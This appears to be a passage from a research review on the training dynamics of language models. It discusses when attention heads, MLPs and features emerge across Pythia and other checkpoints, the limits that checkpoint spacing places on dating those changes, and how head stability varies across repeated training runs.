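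The MLPs seem steadier than the heads. Most begin as general components. Many specialize in particular kinds of question around the time the model's accuracy passes 80%, then usually become general again. However, each MLP contains many neurons, which could change separately while the MLP as a whole still contributes to almost everything. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge this, and also used a much higher cut-off for MLPs, 90%. The comparison therefore does not show that the neurons within MLPs settle before the heads do.

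The model learned different kinds of facts at different times, which suggests that "learning facts" is too broad to be a single stage. It reached 80% accuracy on places after 104 billion tokens and on people's names after 293 billion. Hakimi and colleagues think names take longer because the training data contain many more prominent people than prominent places, so the model has more candidates to choose from.

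The checkpoints also leave out more than two thirds of training. They are about 21 billion tokens apart up to 838 billion tokens, and the next is the finished model, at 2.7 trillion. Because the gap between the last two checkpoints is so long, the overlap of only 0.2 between their fact heads need not mean rapid turnover.

### How much can happen between checkpoints

Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and each gap covers 2.1 billion tokens. The small language model went through all four stages, LM1 to LM4, in about 1.7 billion tokens. If the amount of text sets the pace of development, four such stages could fit between two neighbouring Pythia checkpoints. If the number of weight updates sets the pace, the stages would take 17,000 steps and be easy to separate. It is not obvious which count is the better guide.

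Several changes in Pythia models seem to cluster near the same checkpoints. Induction heads appear around step 1,000. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) found that attention to the previous token emerges at about the same time. *Start Making Sense(s)* reports that at steps 1,000 and 2,000, models become markedly better at distinguishing the meanings of an ambiguous word.

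These changes could be parts of one early reorganization, but their similar timing is weak evidence for this. The public checkpoints in this period are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. Two unrelated changes placed at random between steps 512 and 2,000, on a logarithmic scale, would fall in the same gap about half the time. The changes also do not end together. The Pythia model with 14 million weights was close to its final performance on ambiguous words by step 2,000, while larger models kept improving long afterwards.

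Tracking features instead of heads avoids some of the problems caused by heads changing function, but the gaps between checkpoints still limit how precisely changes can be dated. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders, which learn a single set of features for a model's activity at several checkpoints. The researchers estimate how much each feature contributes to the right answer at each checkpoint, so they can see when a feature becomes useful even if different heads produce it. One comparison uses checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. It can show that two features became useful between 1 and 4 billion tokens, but they might have done so 2 billion tokens apart.

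The method also selects the ten features with the largest effects separately at each checkpoint. This improves on choosing only the features that matter at the end, because it keeps those that matter early and then fade.

### One training run per model

Olsson and colleagues had only one training run of each model, as did Xu, so neither could build a null model from other runs.

Trott studied nine training runs for each of four Pythia models with up to 410 million weights. The timing of previous-token attention was consistent across runs. A single curve for the strongest previous-token head at each step explained 95% of the variation across all 36 runs, although larger models developed this attention somewhat earlier and more steeply. The heads' positions in the network varied much more than their timing.

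A kind of head may therefore appear at about the same point in training across runs, even if its location differs. But regular timing is not evidence of coupling, since it could come from the architecture and training settings that the runs share. The widely spaced checkpoints could also make the runs look more alike than they are.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of each of their smaller models and five copies of models the size of GPT-2 small (124 million weights). They compared each head's attention with that of the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again toward the last layer. The residual stream differed less between copies than the heads did.

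This makes it risky to generalize about the middle layers from one run, and Xu found most of the induction heads in the three larger models in those layers. Bali and colleagues found that heads became more similar across copies when they trained the models with weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large. So how repeatably a head develops depends partly on a training setting that may have little effect on the model's overall performance.
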